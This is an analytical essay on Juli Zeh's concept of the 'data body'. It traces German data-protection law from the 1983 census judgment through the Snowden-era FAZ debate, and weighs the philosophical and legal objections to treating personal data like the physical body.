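# Juli Zeh on the "data body" and digital self-determination

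## Juli Zeh, the FAZ debate and the essays

Juli Zeh, born in Bonn in 1974, is a German novelist and trained jurist. In newspaper essays of the 2010s, she criticised the mass collection of personal data by intelligence services and internet companies. She argued that a person's data form a "Datenkörper", or data body, which is part of the person rather than their property and deserves the same legal protection as the physical body.

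The idea belongs to the debate that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed the extent of surveillance of digital communication. Over the following year, the arts pages of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a conservative daily, became a leading German forum for arguing about how to respond. Zeh could build on the right to informational self-determination, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had recognised in 1983.

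### A jurist who writes novels

Zeh studied law in Passau and Leipzig and in 2003 passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to become judges. She holds a doctorate in international law from Saarland University and a degree from the German Institute for Literature in Leipzig. Her first novel, *Adler und Engel* (*Eagles and Angels*), came out in 2001, and her novels have since appeared in 35 languages. Brandenburg's state parliament elected her to the state's constitutional court in 2018, and she took up the honorary post in January 2019. She wrote the essays on data before she joined the court.

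In *Echoes and Oscillations*, a dissertation on Zeh's work, Richter (2016) places her in the line of Heinrich Böll and Günter Grass, post-war novelists who routinely intervened in politics. Zeh described her role more modestly in a radio interview, where she accepted something like a personal responsibility to speak up but did not extend it to writers in general. Richter also quotes a 2012 newspaper interview in which Zeh called her picture of the human being very old-fashioned. That picture is the Enlightenment's "mündiger Bürger", a citizen fit to judge independently.

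Her objections to state data collection are older than the Snowden affair. *Nachts sind das Tiere*, a collection of essays and speeches (Zeh, 2014), reprints a short piece from 2005 called "Auf der anderen Straßenseite" ("On the other side of the street"). Zeh writes that hardly anyone can recite the human rights beyond the first few articles, yet nobody can imagine rejecting them. Her first example of a right beyond dispute is physical integrity. She compares human rights violations to pictures on large billboards, which people recognise only from across the street. Germans see violations in Turkey or China, but at home they accept dragnet searches, state access to private bank accounts, wider wiretapping powers and the fingerprinting of blameless citizens as "necessary". The essay contains both halves of her later argument, a right to bodily integrity that everyone accepts and a practice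 of data collection that few people mind, but Zeh does not yet connect them.

Four years later she and the novelist Ilija Trojanow published *Angriff auf die Freiheit* ("Attack on Freedom"), a polemic against the security laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its subtitle lists its targets as security mania, the surveillance state and the dismantling of civil rights. That same year she published the novel *Corpus Delicti* (*The Method*), about a state that makes health a civic duty and monitors its citizens' bodies to enforce it.

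Zeh's book with Trojanow led lawyers to consult her on data protection. Dreyer (2011) interviewed her for a Berlin law journal about the first census since German reunification. The authorities started from registers they already held, created a data record for every citizen, and questioned only a sample of people directly. The census was an apt occasion to discuss data protection, since German data protection law owes its constitutional basis to an earlier census.

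### The census judgment of 1983

West Germany had planned a full count of its population for April 1983. Citizens lodged constitutional complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court halted the count two weeks before it was due, and on 15 December 1983 it gave judgment. The Basic Law, the German constitution, does not mention data. The court derived a right from two provisions that it does contain, the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) and the free development of the personality in Article 2(1). It called this right informational self-determination: in principle, each person decides who may learn and use his or her personal data. (Physical integrity stands in the next paragraph of the same article, Article 2(2).)

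The reasoning starts from the difference between paper files and electronic records. A paper file sits in one office, and someone has to go and find it. Electronic records last indefinitely, an official can call them up in seconds from any distance, and authorities can combine their holdings into a more or less complete picture of a personality, which the person concerned can neither check nor correct. Nobody can therefore judge how sensitive a piece of information is by looking at it alone. Even a harmless address or date of birth can become revealing when it is joined to other data. Augsberg and Gehring (2022) open *Datensouveränität*, their collection on data sovereignty, with the conclusion of this reasoning, that under automatic data processing there is no longer any "trivial" datum. They add that four decades of technical development have more than confirmed it.

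The court held that people who cannot tell what others know about them lose some of their freedom to plan and decide. Someone unsure whether the authorities record unusual behaviour and keep the record will try not to attract attention. A person who expects officials to register attendance at a demonstration, or membership of a citizens' initiative, may stay at home and so give up the freedoms of assembly and association, even though nobody has forbidden anything. In a passage that Augsberg and Gehring quote, the court said that self-determination requires both the freedom to decide on an action and the real possibility of acting on that decision. It held that the loss of this freedom also harms the public, because a democracy depends on citizens who are willing to take part.

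The uncertainty alone causes this harm, even if no one misuses the data. People who object to surveillance on this ground therefore do not have to show that an official has read a particular e-mail, which became a considerable advantage once the surveillance in question was secret.

The court explicitly limited this right. No one has absolute control over "their" data, because people live among others and depend on communicating with them, and information about a person also depicts a social reality that does not belong to that person alone. The state may therefore collect personal data without consent where an overriding public interest requires it. It needs a statute clear enough for citizens to see what they must disclose and for what purpose, it may collect only what that purpose requires, and it must build in organisational and procedural safeguards. The judges applied these conditions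 to the census and upheld most of the questionnaire, but struck down the rules that allowed officials to pass census data to other authorities, including for correcting local population registers. The census took place in 1987 under a new law.

Augsberg and Gehring make a similar argument about the present. They write that self-determination would be overstretched and illusory if it meant full control at every moment, and that deliberately giving one's data to others can itself be an exercise of self-determination. A theory that treats data as part of a person's body has to account for this.

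### Snowden's disclosures and Schirrmacher's arts pages

In 1983 the concern was a government collecting data by questionnaire. From June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* reported surveillance on a larger scale, drawing on documents that Snowden had copied. Under a programme called PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, obtained e-mails, chats and stored files from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic across the Atlantic, in a programme called Tempora. In October *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had also targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. According to the *Jahrbuch Netzpolitik 2014* (2014), a yearbook of digital politics, attention turned in 2014 to Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst.

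The important discovery for the argument about data bodies was that intelligence agencies were taking data that people had given to companies, more or less willingly, in exchange for a free service. Critics of state surveillance now had to criticize the internet business as well.

Frank Schirrmacher, one of the FAZ's publishers, ran its *Feuilleton*, the arts section, which in German newspapers also carries long essays on politics and science. Augstein (2017), in *Reclaim Autonomy*, credits him with turning it into a workshop for criticism of digital modernity. Augstein also quotes his view that the military and economic spheres had fused, with private firms producing data with military precision and armies and secret services exploiting it by commercial standards of efficiency and risk. Schirrmacher was interested in these issues well before Snowden. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in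 2010, the authorities closed Europe's airspace on the basis of a computer simulation, without measurements, and he took this as a sign that officials no longer dared to decide against a calculated probability.

The paper's conservatism also mattered, because an attack on Google and the NSA would have surprised nobody in a left-wing weekly. Augstein, who publishes such a weekly, calls Schirrmacher's undertaking a left-wing project, though he has an obvious interest in claiming it for his side. When *Der Spiegel* asked Schirrmacher whether he would mind the label, he replied that he did not think he had changed.

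The debate entered party politics in February 2014, when Martin Schulz, a Social Democrat and then President of the European Parliament, warned in the FAZ of "technological totalitarianism". He feared a combination of companies that reduce people to calculable consumers and a state that treats all citizens as suspects. Edge's *Schirrmacher's Heritage* describes Schulz as Schirrmacher's intellectual sparring partner in politics. Schulz's phrase became the title of the volume that collected the debate, *Technologischer Totalitarismus* (2015). Schirrmacher, its editor, had died in June 2014.

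Frankfurter Buchmesse's *KI Kollektion 2018 Books on tour* (2018) lists Zeh and Schulz as contributors to the book alongside the technology critics Evgeny Morozov and Jaron Lanier, the liberal former interior minister Gerhart Baum and, from the side being criticized, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google.

The critics did not agree on a remedy. In *Rules for the digital world*, which the FAZ printed on 28 February, the poet Enzensberger (2014) advised people who are not hackers or cryptographers to start by throwing away their mobile phones. The sociologist Armin Nassehi, in *Big Data oder Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?* (2014), also in the FAZ, found the usual reaction to big data very traditional because it tried to shield the private sphere from outside access. He thought that privacy itself needed a closer look before it could serve as the standard of criticism. Zeh wanted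 legislation rather than withdrawal or a re-examination of privacy. The jacket text of her collection sets her apart from the users who were hurriedly closing their Facebook accounts.

Beckedahl and Meister's *Ueberwachtes Netz* also collected essays on the affair by digital rights activists and lawyers, several of them on interception law and the protection of cloud data. The FAZ had different readers, including ministers and people who had never considered themselves interested in the internet.

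### The texts and their dates

Zeh's writings on the subject from these months are scattered over newspapers and a book.

| Text | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| "Deutschland ist ein Überwachungsstaat" ("Germany is a surveillance state"), with Ilija Trojanow and the essayist Carolin Emcke | 25 July 2013 | Faz.net |
| "Digitaler Zwilling" ("Digital twin") | 2013 | collected in *Nachts sind das Tiere* |
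| International writers' appeal against mass surveillance, as co-organiser | 10 December 2013 | 30 newspapers worldwide |
| "Schützt den Datenkörper!" ("Protect the data body!") | February 2014 | FAZ |
| "Wo bleibt der digitale Code Civil?" ("Where is the digital Code civil?") | 2014 | collected in *Nachts sind das Tiere* |
| Open letter to Angela Merkel | 15 May 2014 | collected in *Nachts sind das Tiere* |

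Richter identifies "Digitaler Zwilling" and the Code civil essay, named after the French civil code of 1804, as the two essays in which Zeh deals specifically with the need for a political answer to the digital upheaval. A third piece in the collection, "#neuland", takes its title from a remark by Merkel. When a reporter asked her about PRISM in June 2013, she said the internet was "Neuland" (uncharted territory) for everyone.

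"Schützt den Datenkörper!" and "Wo bleibt der digitale Code Civil?" may be the same essay under two titles. They date from the same year, and Zeh calls for legal protection in both. One would expect her to have included "Schützt den Datenkörper!" in *Nachts sind das Tiere*, but the contents page lists no essay with "Datenkörper" in its title. Newspapers often write their own headlines, and authors often restore theirs in a book. This evidence makes it plausible that the two are the same essay but does not prove it. Even if they are, the wording may differ, because Zeh's collection prints revised versions. A sentence from the book is therefore safe evidence of what she thought in 2014, but not of what the FAZ printed in February.

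The blog European Spectator (2014) reprinted the appeal of December 2013 with the names of its seven organisers, among them Zeh, Trojanow and the Austrian novelist Eva Menasse. More than 500 writers from around the world signed it, including several Nobel laureates. They warned that with a few clicks the state can reach a person's phone, e-mail, social networks and searches, and that together with internet corporations it can predict what that person will buy and do. They called the inviolable integrity of the individual the basic pillar of democracy, and went on: "Human integrity extends beyond the physical body." The sentence is not Zeh's alone, but the central claim of the data body appeared in it two months before the essay in the FAZ.

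## What the data body is, and whether the comparison with the body holds

Because Zeh counts data as part of the person they concern, her data body would include someone's e-mails, searches and location records, no matter who stores them. The American artists' group Critical Art Ensemble had already used the term in the 1990s for the sum of the files on an individual. The group regarded the data body as a tool of the police and of business, while Zeh treats it as something vulnerable.

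### A forerunner in fiction

Zeh had already connected data with bodies in her novel *Corpus Delicti* (2009), which imagines a mid-21st-century state called the Method that derives its authority from keeping people healthy. The preface, supposedly by the state's chief ideologist, Heinrich Kramer, begins with the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. The Method expects all citizens to pursue this ideal. A review by Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German association critical of genetic technology, notes that citizens usually cooperate actively in their own administration. They have chips in their upper arms that hold health data, file reports on their sleep and diet, and complete a set amount of exercise.

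Mia Holl, a biologist, believes in all this until her brother Moritz kills himself in prison. In *Juli Zeh*, written for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Peschel (2018) recounts that Mia neglects her routine in her grief and the chip reveals the lapse. A court takes up her case although she has harmed no one. It knows her condition only from her data and treats a gap in the data as a symptom.

Moritz had gone to prison for murder because his DNA matched traces on the victim. Mia's lawyer discovers that Moritz had leukaemia as a child and received bone marrow from a donor, whose DNA he carried in his blood afterwards. The donor was the murderer. The state had treated the DNA record as proof of one man's identity, but it matched two men. The novel's title suits this plot. According to teaching material from Lehrerfortbildung BW, a corpus delicti is a piece of evidence, and "corpus" also means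 body.

Juster's *Juli Zehs Corpus Delicti* draws on a later book in which Zeh answered questions about the novel. Zeh had read Michel Foucault and Giorgio Agamben on biopolitics, the government of people through their bodies. She objected that social success, and even the size of insurance contributions, increasingly depended on fitness, when the body should belong to each person's inviolable intimate sphere. She did not expect a health dictatorship. The teaching sheet *Juli Zeh* (2024) reprints a passage in which she explains that dystopias exaggerate present developments to make them visible and are not forecasts.

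In the novel, data are still a means of getting at the physical body. Mia eventually cuts the chip out of her arm like a splinter. The data body of 2014 is a different idea because it treats data as part of the person, so nobody can cut them out.

### Privacy, property and the right of 2008

In *Data, love, and bodies*, Koellner reads the novel as opening a discussion of the value of privacy in the information age. Privacy covers less than the data body does. It keeps others out of a particular sphere, such as the home or an intimate conversation, and people give some of it up when they publish something about themselves. A body, however, stays protected in public. Someone who sunbathes on a crowded beach has not agreed to let strangers touch them, and in Zeh's view someone who posts holiday photographs has not agreed to let strangers compile a profile of them.

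Data property is the rival idea that personal data belong to people as goods they can sell or license. The Swiss journalist Hannes Grassegger, in *Das Kapital bin Ich* ("I am the capital"), wants people to establish ownership of themselves in the digital world and use it for their own benefit. The jurist Fezer calls for a system of digital property alongside contract law, and for a special fund of data to serve citizens' interests.

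*Rechte des Körpers*, a volume on law and the body, takes up Kant's distinction between an inner and an outer "mine and thine". A coat is mine in the outer sense, so I can sell it, while my freedom is mine in the inner sense. Kant concluded that people are their own masters but not their own property, so they cannot dispose of themselves as they please. Data as Zeh describes them belong on the inner side. The writers' appeal that she co-organised in 2013 was less consistent, because its signatories wrote of the data that "it belongs to us" and called surveillance "theft", which is an offence against property.

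The usual objection to data property is that data are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung (2019), the FAZ's Sunday sister paper, contrasted digital goods, which are not scarce in this way, with a desk chair, which only one person can sit on. It warned that something like patent protection for data would hold back progress. It added that people are not defenceless without ownership, because data protection law already gives them control. Non-rivalry is a strong argument against property, which exists largely to settle who may use a scarce thing. It is a weaker argument against the data body, because the law's reasons for protecting bodies from assault do not depend on scarcity.

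German law also contains a right that sounds very close to Zeh's. In February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a North Rhine-Westphalia statute that let the state's domestic intelligence service secretly hack into computers. Gerhart Baum, who later contributed to Schirrmacher's volume, was one of the complainants. The court found a gap in the existing rights. Secrecy of telecommunications protects messages in transit, and the inviolability of the home does not help someone carrying a laptop through town. Informational self-determination dealt with individual acts of data collection, whereas an intruder in a computer gets an enormous amount of data at once. The court therefore derived a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. It allowed secret intrusion only where facts indicate a concrete danger to an interest of overriding importance,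 such as life or liberty, and in principle only with a judge's order.

"Integrity" here means that nobody has tampered with the system. The 2008 right covers computers and phones that people use as their own and that can hold enough data to reveal much of their lives. Zeh's data body would include an advertising company's profile of a customer, but the 2008 right does not cover that profile because it is stored on the company's servers, which the customer does not use as his or her own.

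### Balkan's version: the phone as part of the self

The designer and activist Aral Balkan reached a similar position in *The nature of the self in the digital age*, a 2016 article for Zeit Online. He argues that people who write down a thought on a phone are extending their own minds, so the phone lies within the boundaries of the self. He rejects the common picture of the phone as a butler who takes notes for his master, in which surveillance means listening in on two parties, much as the Stasi, the East German secret police, bugged homes. When the FBI was trying to make Apple unlock an iPhone, others compared this to opening a safe. Balkan replied that his phone is no more like a safe than his brain is, and called such access an assault.

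Balkan's other argument starts with a figurine, which a 3D printer can copy exactly if it has enough data about it. He argues that a company with enough data about a human being can likewise build a simulation of that person, and concludes that "data about you is you." He compares the business of selling such data with slavery, the selling of bodies.

These arguments do not support each other as well as Balkan supposes. A phone may extend its owner's mind because the owner relies on it to remember things, but a company's log of clicks does not extend anyone's memory, least of all that of the user, who has never seen it. A printed copy of a figurine is a separate object, so smashing it leaves the original whole. Balkan has shown that a good copy gives its holder knowledge and power. This is a weaker claim than that the copy is identical to the original, though it may be all that Zeh needs.

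The device argument is stronger where technology enters the body. In *Wo der Mensch anfängt*, Fröhlich (2018) discusses brain-computer interfaces, which pass information directly between a brain and a circuit, and finds that the once clear line between people and their tools has dissolved. German law generally treats a firmly implanted device as part of the body and a phone in a pocket as a thing.

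Balkan sees no need for a new internet bill of rights, because he thinks existing human rights already apply. The writers' appeal, by contrast, called for an "International Bill of Digital Rights", according to the announcement in *to curb massive surveillance* (2013).

### The argument step by step

Zeh's case for equal protection can be set out as follows.

1. A person's data represent that person. Zeh states this, since it is what the term "data body" means.
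2. Whoever holds the data can act on the person. Zeh states this together with the other organisers of the appeal, who wrote that the prediction of behaviour robs people of free will.
3. The law protects the body because acting on a body is acting on the person. The reader has to supply this. In her essay of 2005 Zeh explains human rights in general as lessons from bad experience with excessive state power, but she gives no reason specific to the body.
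4. Acting on people through their data is as serious as acting on them through their bodies. The reader has to supply this as well.
5. Data therefore deserve the same protection as the body. This is Zeh's conclusion.

In a reply to Martin Schulz in the FAZ in April 2014, the leading Green politician Katrin Göring-Eckardt challenged the idea that data represent the person, arguing that people are more contradictory than their digital twins. She was surely right, but even incomplete or incorrect data can affect people when others use them to make decisions. Moritz Holl, for example, went to prison because of a misleading DNA record.

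The reason for protecting the body has good support in German case law. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a man who had stored sperm before an operation that would leave him infertile. The clinic destroyed it by mistake. The court awarded him 25,000 marks for bodily injury, although nobody had touched him. It reasoned that the law protects a person's existence and self-determination as they take shape in the body, rather than bodily matter as such. Cells stored in order to have children therefore still count as part of the body. This is probably the best precedent for a data body, because it shows that part of the body can be stored outside it. But the cells were meant to serve a bodily function later, and a browsing history is not. Jurists are still working on the question. Maatz's *Schriftenverzeichnis*, a list of publications, includes a 2024 article on the "expansion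 of the human body" in tort law, which was republished in 2026 in a volume called *Humanmedizinische Datenkörper*.

The weak point is the claim that violating the data body is as serious as violating the physical one. Employers and landlords can also affect people, often drastically, but nobody concludes that a job or a flat is part of the body. A blow injures directly, whereas a profile usually does harm only when someone uses it to refuse a loan or order an arrest, or when the person it describes gives in to a targeted advertisement. Some of these results are worse than a bruise, but many are trivial, so a rule that treated every use of data like an assault would be hard to defend.

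### What the same protection would mean in German law

German law does not protect the body absolutely. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law guarantees physical integrity but permits interference on the basis of a statute. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, a doctor may take blood from a suspect by force if this poses no danger to health. A judge normally has to order it, with exceptions for urgent cases and drink-driving. The interference must also be proportionate, and on that ground the Constitutional Court in 1963 stopped an attempt to draw spinal fluid from a defendant in a minor case. Investigators may use the blood only for criminal proceedings already under way and must destroy it once they no longer need it.

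If these rules applied to data, the state could still collect it, and many of the conditions would resemble those that the court attached to informational self-determination in 1983. The greatest difference would be in mass collection. When the police want DNA samples from a large group to find out who committed a serious crime, German law requires a judge's order and the written consent of everyone who takes part. An intelligence service that gathers the communications of whole populations does so without asking anyone, which would not be allowed if data had the same protection as the body.

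Consent usually makes an interference with the body lawful, but before medical treatment a doctor must explain the procedure in conversation. Clicking to accept terms of use that hardly anyone reads would fall well short of that. Even with consent, an injury remains unlawful under section 228 of the Criminal Code if the act offends against good morals, which the courts find mainly where there is a concrete danger of death. If data were treated the same way, some uses would stay illegal whatever the user had agreed to. It is difficult to say which, because data have no obvious counterpart to mortal danger.

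The Transplantation Act makes it a crime to trade in organs meant for treating patients. An equivalent ban for data would threaten every service that users get in exchange for information about themselves. Yet the law is less strict about parts of the body that grow back. People may sell their hair, and blood donors may receive an allowance for their expenses. Data are even easier to part with than hair, since the seller keeps them. But the organ ban also protects people in need from selling what better-off people would keep, and this reason applies to data too. It supports a ban on selling particularly revealing data, such as medical records, more than a ban on all trade.

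### Four hard cases

A chat belongs to two people. If one wants to delete it and the other wants to keep it, both can appeal to their data bodies. The comparison cannot settle the dispute, because a physical body belongs to only one person. The best reply is to apply the comparison only to intrusions by outsiders. Neither participant has to tolerate an intelligence service reading the messages, whatever they may owe each other.

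Genes are a harder case because even the physical body yields data about other people. In 2010 about 2,400 men around Dörpen in Lower Saxony gave DNA samples after a rape. Two of the samples nearly matched the traces, which led the police to the offender, a teenage relative of both men. He had given no sample himself. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the investigators should not have used the near match in this way, but upheld the conviction. Parliament has since allowed such comparisons with close relatives. Commercial databases raise the same problem on a larger scale. *You Still See Me* (2024) uses the breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe to illustrate what it calls the collective influence of data. The attackers broke into some 14,000 accounts and, through a feature for finding relatives, reached information about nearly seven million people. One sibling cannot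 consent for another, but giving every relative a veto would prevent people from having their own genes tested. The idea of a body with clear boundaries does not help resolve this conflict.

Physical integrity also covers interference that does no damage. Since a judgment of 1894, German courts have treated an operation without consent as bodily injury even if it succeeds. The patient has been wronged because someone else made the decision. Copying data can be a wrong for the same reason, even though it leaves the original intact and the person concerned may never notice. It is worse than a wound in one respect, because a wound may heal but nobody can be certain of having recovered every copy.

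Predictions made from other people's data create the greatest difficulty, because the company need not take the predicted fact from the person. *You Still See Me* describes the ordinary form of this, collaborative filtering, in which a service recommends things to a user based on what similar users liked. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) gives more troubling examples of what it calls predictive privacy harm. In 2009, researchers showed that they could infer a Facebook user's sexual orientation from their friends. In a much-repeated story from 2012, the American retailer Target noticed that a teenager shopped like other pregnant women and worked out that she was pregnant.

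A defender of the data body can answer that the prediction becomes part of that body as soon as it refers to a particular person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports this with the example of a loan customer who gives only her name and address. An AI agent infers from these that she is a woman in a small town. That inference is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the book argues that merely making the inference is unlawful unless it has a purpose she knows about. It concedes that such duties assume the inference is explicit enough for someone to find.

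The drawback of this answer is that her data body would now contain strangers' guesses, some of them false, and would grow without her doing anything. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) examines the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", for instance depression from the colours of someone's photographs. If that were true, the legal distinction between sensitive and harmless data would be hard to maintain, but the paper warns against accepting the claim wholesale. Zeh's argument does not depend on the claim, because a false prediction of depression can lose someone a job as easily as a true one.

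### Nassehi and Mühlhoff

In *Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?*, published in the FAZ, Nassehi (2014) argued that critics of big data wanted to save a form of privacy that had never existed. Modern states have governed with data since the 18th century. When Germany founded its imperial statistical office in 1872, it kept the figures secret because officials understood that statistics were an instrument of power. Doctors, teachers and judges used such knowledge to turn people into reasonable patients, pupils and citizens. Following Foucault, Nassehi held that the autonomous private person was itself a product of observation and confession, and he considered it superficial to believe that people could demand rights to protection against the state.

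The history is persuasive, but the conclusion about rights does not follow. The right to physical integrity has a history too. German parents could lawfully hit their children until 2000, and nobody defends hitting them on the ground that this protection is recent. The census judgment also shows that citizens could demand protection from a data-collecting state and get some of it. Nassehi himself acknowledged that 19th-century statisticians looked for the average man, whereas big data makes it possible to draw conclusions about individuals. He even ended close to Zeh, suggesting that the net may have become an extension of the person, though he thought people might have to get used to this, while she wanted a law.

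The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff raises a problem that is harder to fit into the idea of a data body. In *We Need to Think Data Protection Beyond Privacy* (2020), written as governments were planning Covid tracking apps, he warned that digitalisation would advance "algorithmic social selection", the sorting of people by computer. He later developed the concept of predictive privacy, which a company violates when it uses many people's data to predict sensitive information about someone else, without that person's knowledge or against their will. The people who supplied the data may all have agreed, and may have suffered no harm themselves. In *Data Love*, Simanowski reports a comparison with the environment that makes the same point: sharing one's own data freely, like using energy, is not a purely personal matter.

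In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Mühlhoff and the jurist Hannah Ruschemeier focus on the trained model rather than the data. A hospital might train a model to recognise an illness, and an insurer might later use it to sort applicants. The model often contains no data about identifiable people, so it is part of nobody's data body, yet whoever has it can make predictions about millions. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose that a model's purpose should bind anyone who trains, passes on or reuses it.

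Zeh's defenders can reply that the harm still reaches individuals, and that an applicant whom the insurer rejects needs an individual right. That is true once there is a decision to contest. Before then, an individual right to withhold data does little. Even if someone withholds all their health data, the insurer can still assess them with a model trained on data from patients who shared theirs.

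## Her case against data collection by states and companies

Most of Zeh's objections to data collection do not depend on comparing personal data to the body. She raised several of them years before she used the term "data body", in disputes over particular German laws, when she was arguing mainly against the state.

### The biometric passport

In 2004 the EU's governments adopted a regulation requiring passports to carry a chip with the holder's photograph and fingerprints. Germany changed its Passport Act to comply in 2007. Zeh lodged a constitutional complaint on 28 January 2008, according to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that opposed the new passports. She asked the Federal Constitutional Court to annul the provisions on the chip and the fingerprints, mainly because she thought they violated informational self-determination.

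Zeh (2008) pointed out in *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Einführung biometrischer Merkmale in Reisepässe*, an interview with a Berlin law journal, that the police compel suspected criminals to give their fingerprints. A state that takes them from everyone who wants a passport therefore places its whole population under suspicion.

Zeh's argument is more convincing when officials search data for people who fit a profile than when they require a fingerprint in everyone's passport, which arguably neither accuses anyone nor singles anyone out. In *Volkszählung „Zensus 2011“*, her interview on the census, Zeh (2011) described a profile made up of country of birth, age, sex, religion and regular visits to a certain mosque. She said that innocent people had ended up in custody because their data matched such a profile. After 11 September 2001 the police in North Rhine-Westphalia searched the records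 of some 5.2 million people for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who had studied and came from particular countries. The search narrowed the records to about 11,000 names but exposed no terrorist. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that the police may search in this way only where there is a concrete danger to an important interest such as life.

The 2008 interviewer also put to Zeh the saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. She replied that privacy has nothing to do with having something to hide, and that in any case the institutions that rule over people decide whether they have something to hide. This is probably her best argument, since it applies even to someone who trusts the present government. Police in the Weimar Republic kept lists of homosexual men, which the Nazis later used to persecute them. Zeh made the same point about the census, arguing that stored data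 would still be there if the danger of abuse became real again, and that East Germany had shown how useful such data are to a dictatorship.

She did not believe that the new passports would stop terrorists. Past attackers had not used forged passports, and suicide bombers do not care whether anyone identifies them. According to Zeh, forgery had not been a problem with the old passports, and no country outside the EU required the new ones, not even the United States. But foreign border officials could copy the fingerprints and do what they liked with them.

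Her complaint faced a procedural obstacle because, since 1986, the Constitutional Court has declined to review German laws that merely carry out binding EU rules, as long as the EU protects fundamental rights to a comparable standard. Zeh argued that in data protection it did not. Her complaint did not overturn the provisions, and the decisive judgment came in another case, after the lawyer Michael Schwarz had sued the city of Bochum for a passport without fingerprints. *Die Aufnahme von Fingerabdrücken in Reisepässe ist rechtens* (2013), a press release by the Gerichtshof der Europäischen Union, the EU's Court of Justice, announced the ruling that taking fingerprints for passports is lawful. The judges accepted that the practice interferes with private life and data protection, but held that preventing the fraudulent use of passports justifies it.

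This purpose is more modest than fighting terrorism, so Zeh's remark about suicide bombers does not affect it. Her claim about forgery affects it only partly, because a fingerprint can also expose someone travelling on a lookalike's genuine passport.

Zeh predicted that, unless people resisted, a Europe-wide database would hold all citizens' fingerprints within a few years. No such database of passport fingerprints exists, and the German Passport Act rules out a national one. However, new German identity cards have also had to contain fingerprints since August 2021.

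### The purpose of the census questions

Zeh accepted that a state sometimes has to count its inhabitants. In the 2011 interview she gave two legitimate reasons, distributing tax revenue among the federal states and drawing constituencies. She said that for these purposes officials need to know only who people are and where they mainly live, not their religion or whether their home has an indoor toilet.

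She wanted the authorities to explain the purpose of each question. She had asked various experts, but none had given her an answer she could follow. She asked, for example, why people had to declare a "migration background", and whether officials assumed that such a person's child needed a different kindergarten place from a "German" child.

A town council might reply that it wants to know how many children will need help with German. It would then have given a reason, which is all Zeh was asking for, and citizens could judge whether that reason was good enough. The Constitutional Court had imposed much the same duty on the state in 1983.

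Zeh went too far when she added that she knew of no recent political mistake caused by a lack of data. Her example was childcare, where she said everyone knew there were too few places and only the will to create more was missing. But the census found about 1.5 million fewer inhabitants than the official figures showed, and large payments between the federal states depended on those figures. This is a good reason to count people, but it doesn't justify census questions about details such as their toilets.

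Zeh was more worried about what officials could do by combining records. Someone who linked the population register with a person's health insurance and tax files would know practically everything about that person. She would also have made the questions voluntary. She said this would have solved the greatest problems with fundamental rights, because people may give the state their data if they wish.

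### The letters to Merkel

People could not avoid the surveillance that Snowden revealed by refusing to fill in a questionnaire. On 25 July 2013, Zeh and other writers published an open letter to Angela Merkel in the FAZ and on the petition site change.org. They complained that individuals could neither control nor find out what the intelligence services collected about them.

They also accused the German government of complicity. Richter quotes their statement that there was a growing impression of the government accepting the conduct of the American and British authorities. Criminal lawyers use the German phrase, "billigend in Kauf genommen", for someone who foresees a harm and puts up with it, as a jurist such as Zeh would have known. The writers asked Merkel whether she wanted the NSA to watch Germans in ways that the constitution forbids to German authorities, and whether her government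 was evading the rule of law instead of defending it. Zeh also returned to her argument about suspicion. Authors for Peace's *America* quotes her calling the surveillance "a historic attack" on the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty.

More than sixty others signed the letter at the start, according to the American magazine Words Without Borders. By September, 67,407 people had signed. On 18 September, four days before the federal election, Zeh and about twenty fellow writers marched to the Chancellery with cardboard boxes that bore this figure and the slogan "No, you can't". They read the letter aloud in front of the security fence. The group had invoked the 1963 March on Washington, and national television covered their march despite its small size.

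Merkel had still not answered Zeh's letter by 2016, according to Richter. She did protest publicly in October 2013, after learning that the NSA had targeted her own phone. Cote (2013), in *Authors protest spying*, reports that Zeh cited the letter as her motive for the international appeal that December. Zeh wrote to Merkel again on 15 May 2014.

Other members of the government defended surveillance on grounds of security. Global Voices (2013), a network of bloggers, describes the outrage when the interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, ranked security above other fundamental rights. Zeh had already said in the census interview that the state may interfere with any fundamental right only as much as necessary and as little as possible.

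This leaves open how much is necessary, and the evidence is mixed. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, examined the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But the board judged that surveillance under the law behind PRISM, the programme Zeh's letter attacked, was valuable. She therefore could not rely on the claim that surveillance is useless, as she had with the passport, and needed to explain why it is wrong even when it works.

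### Self-censorship and steering

One of Zeh's arguments against data collection is that people who feel watched censor themselves. The same argument appears in the census judgment and in the appeal of December 2013, whose signatories wrote that surveillance compromises freedom of thought and opinion.

Siepmann (2026), in *Aufruf zu digitalem Ungehorsam*, a column for the German website netzpolitik.org, illustrates the argument by imagining a small window in her living room through which a state security officer could look in at any time. She would put away her Brecht, switch off a documentary about how terrorists built a bomb, and choose her words carefully when criticising the government to friends. She would also stop reading Wikipedia articles about weapons and attacks. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related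 subjects fell from June 2013, when Snowden's disclosures began. Page views cannot show what individual readers were thinking, but the timing is consistent with the argument.

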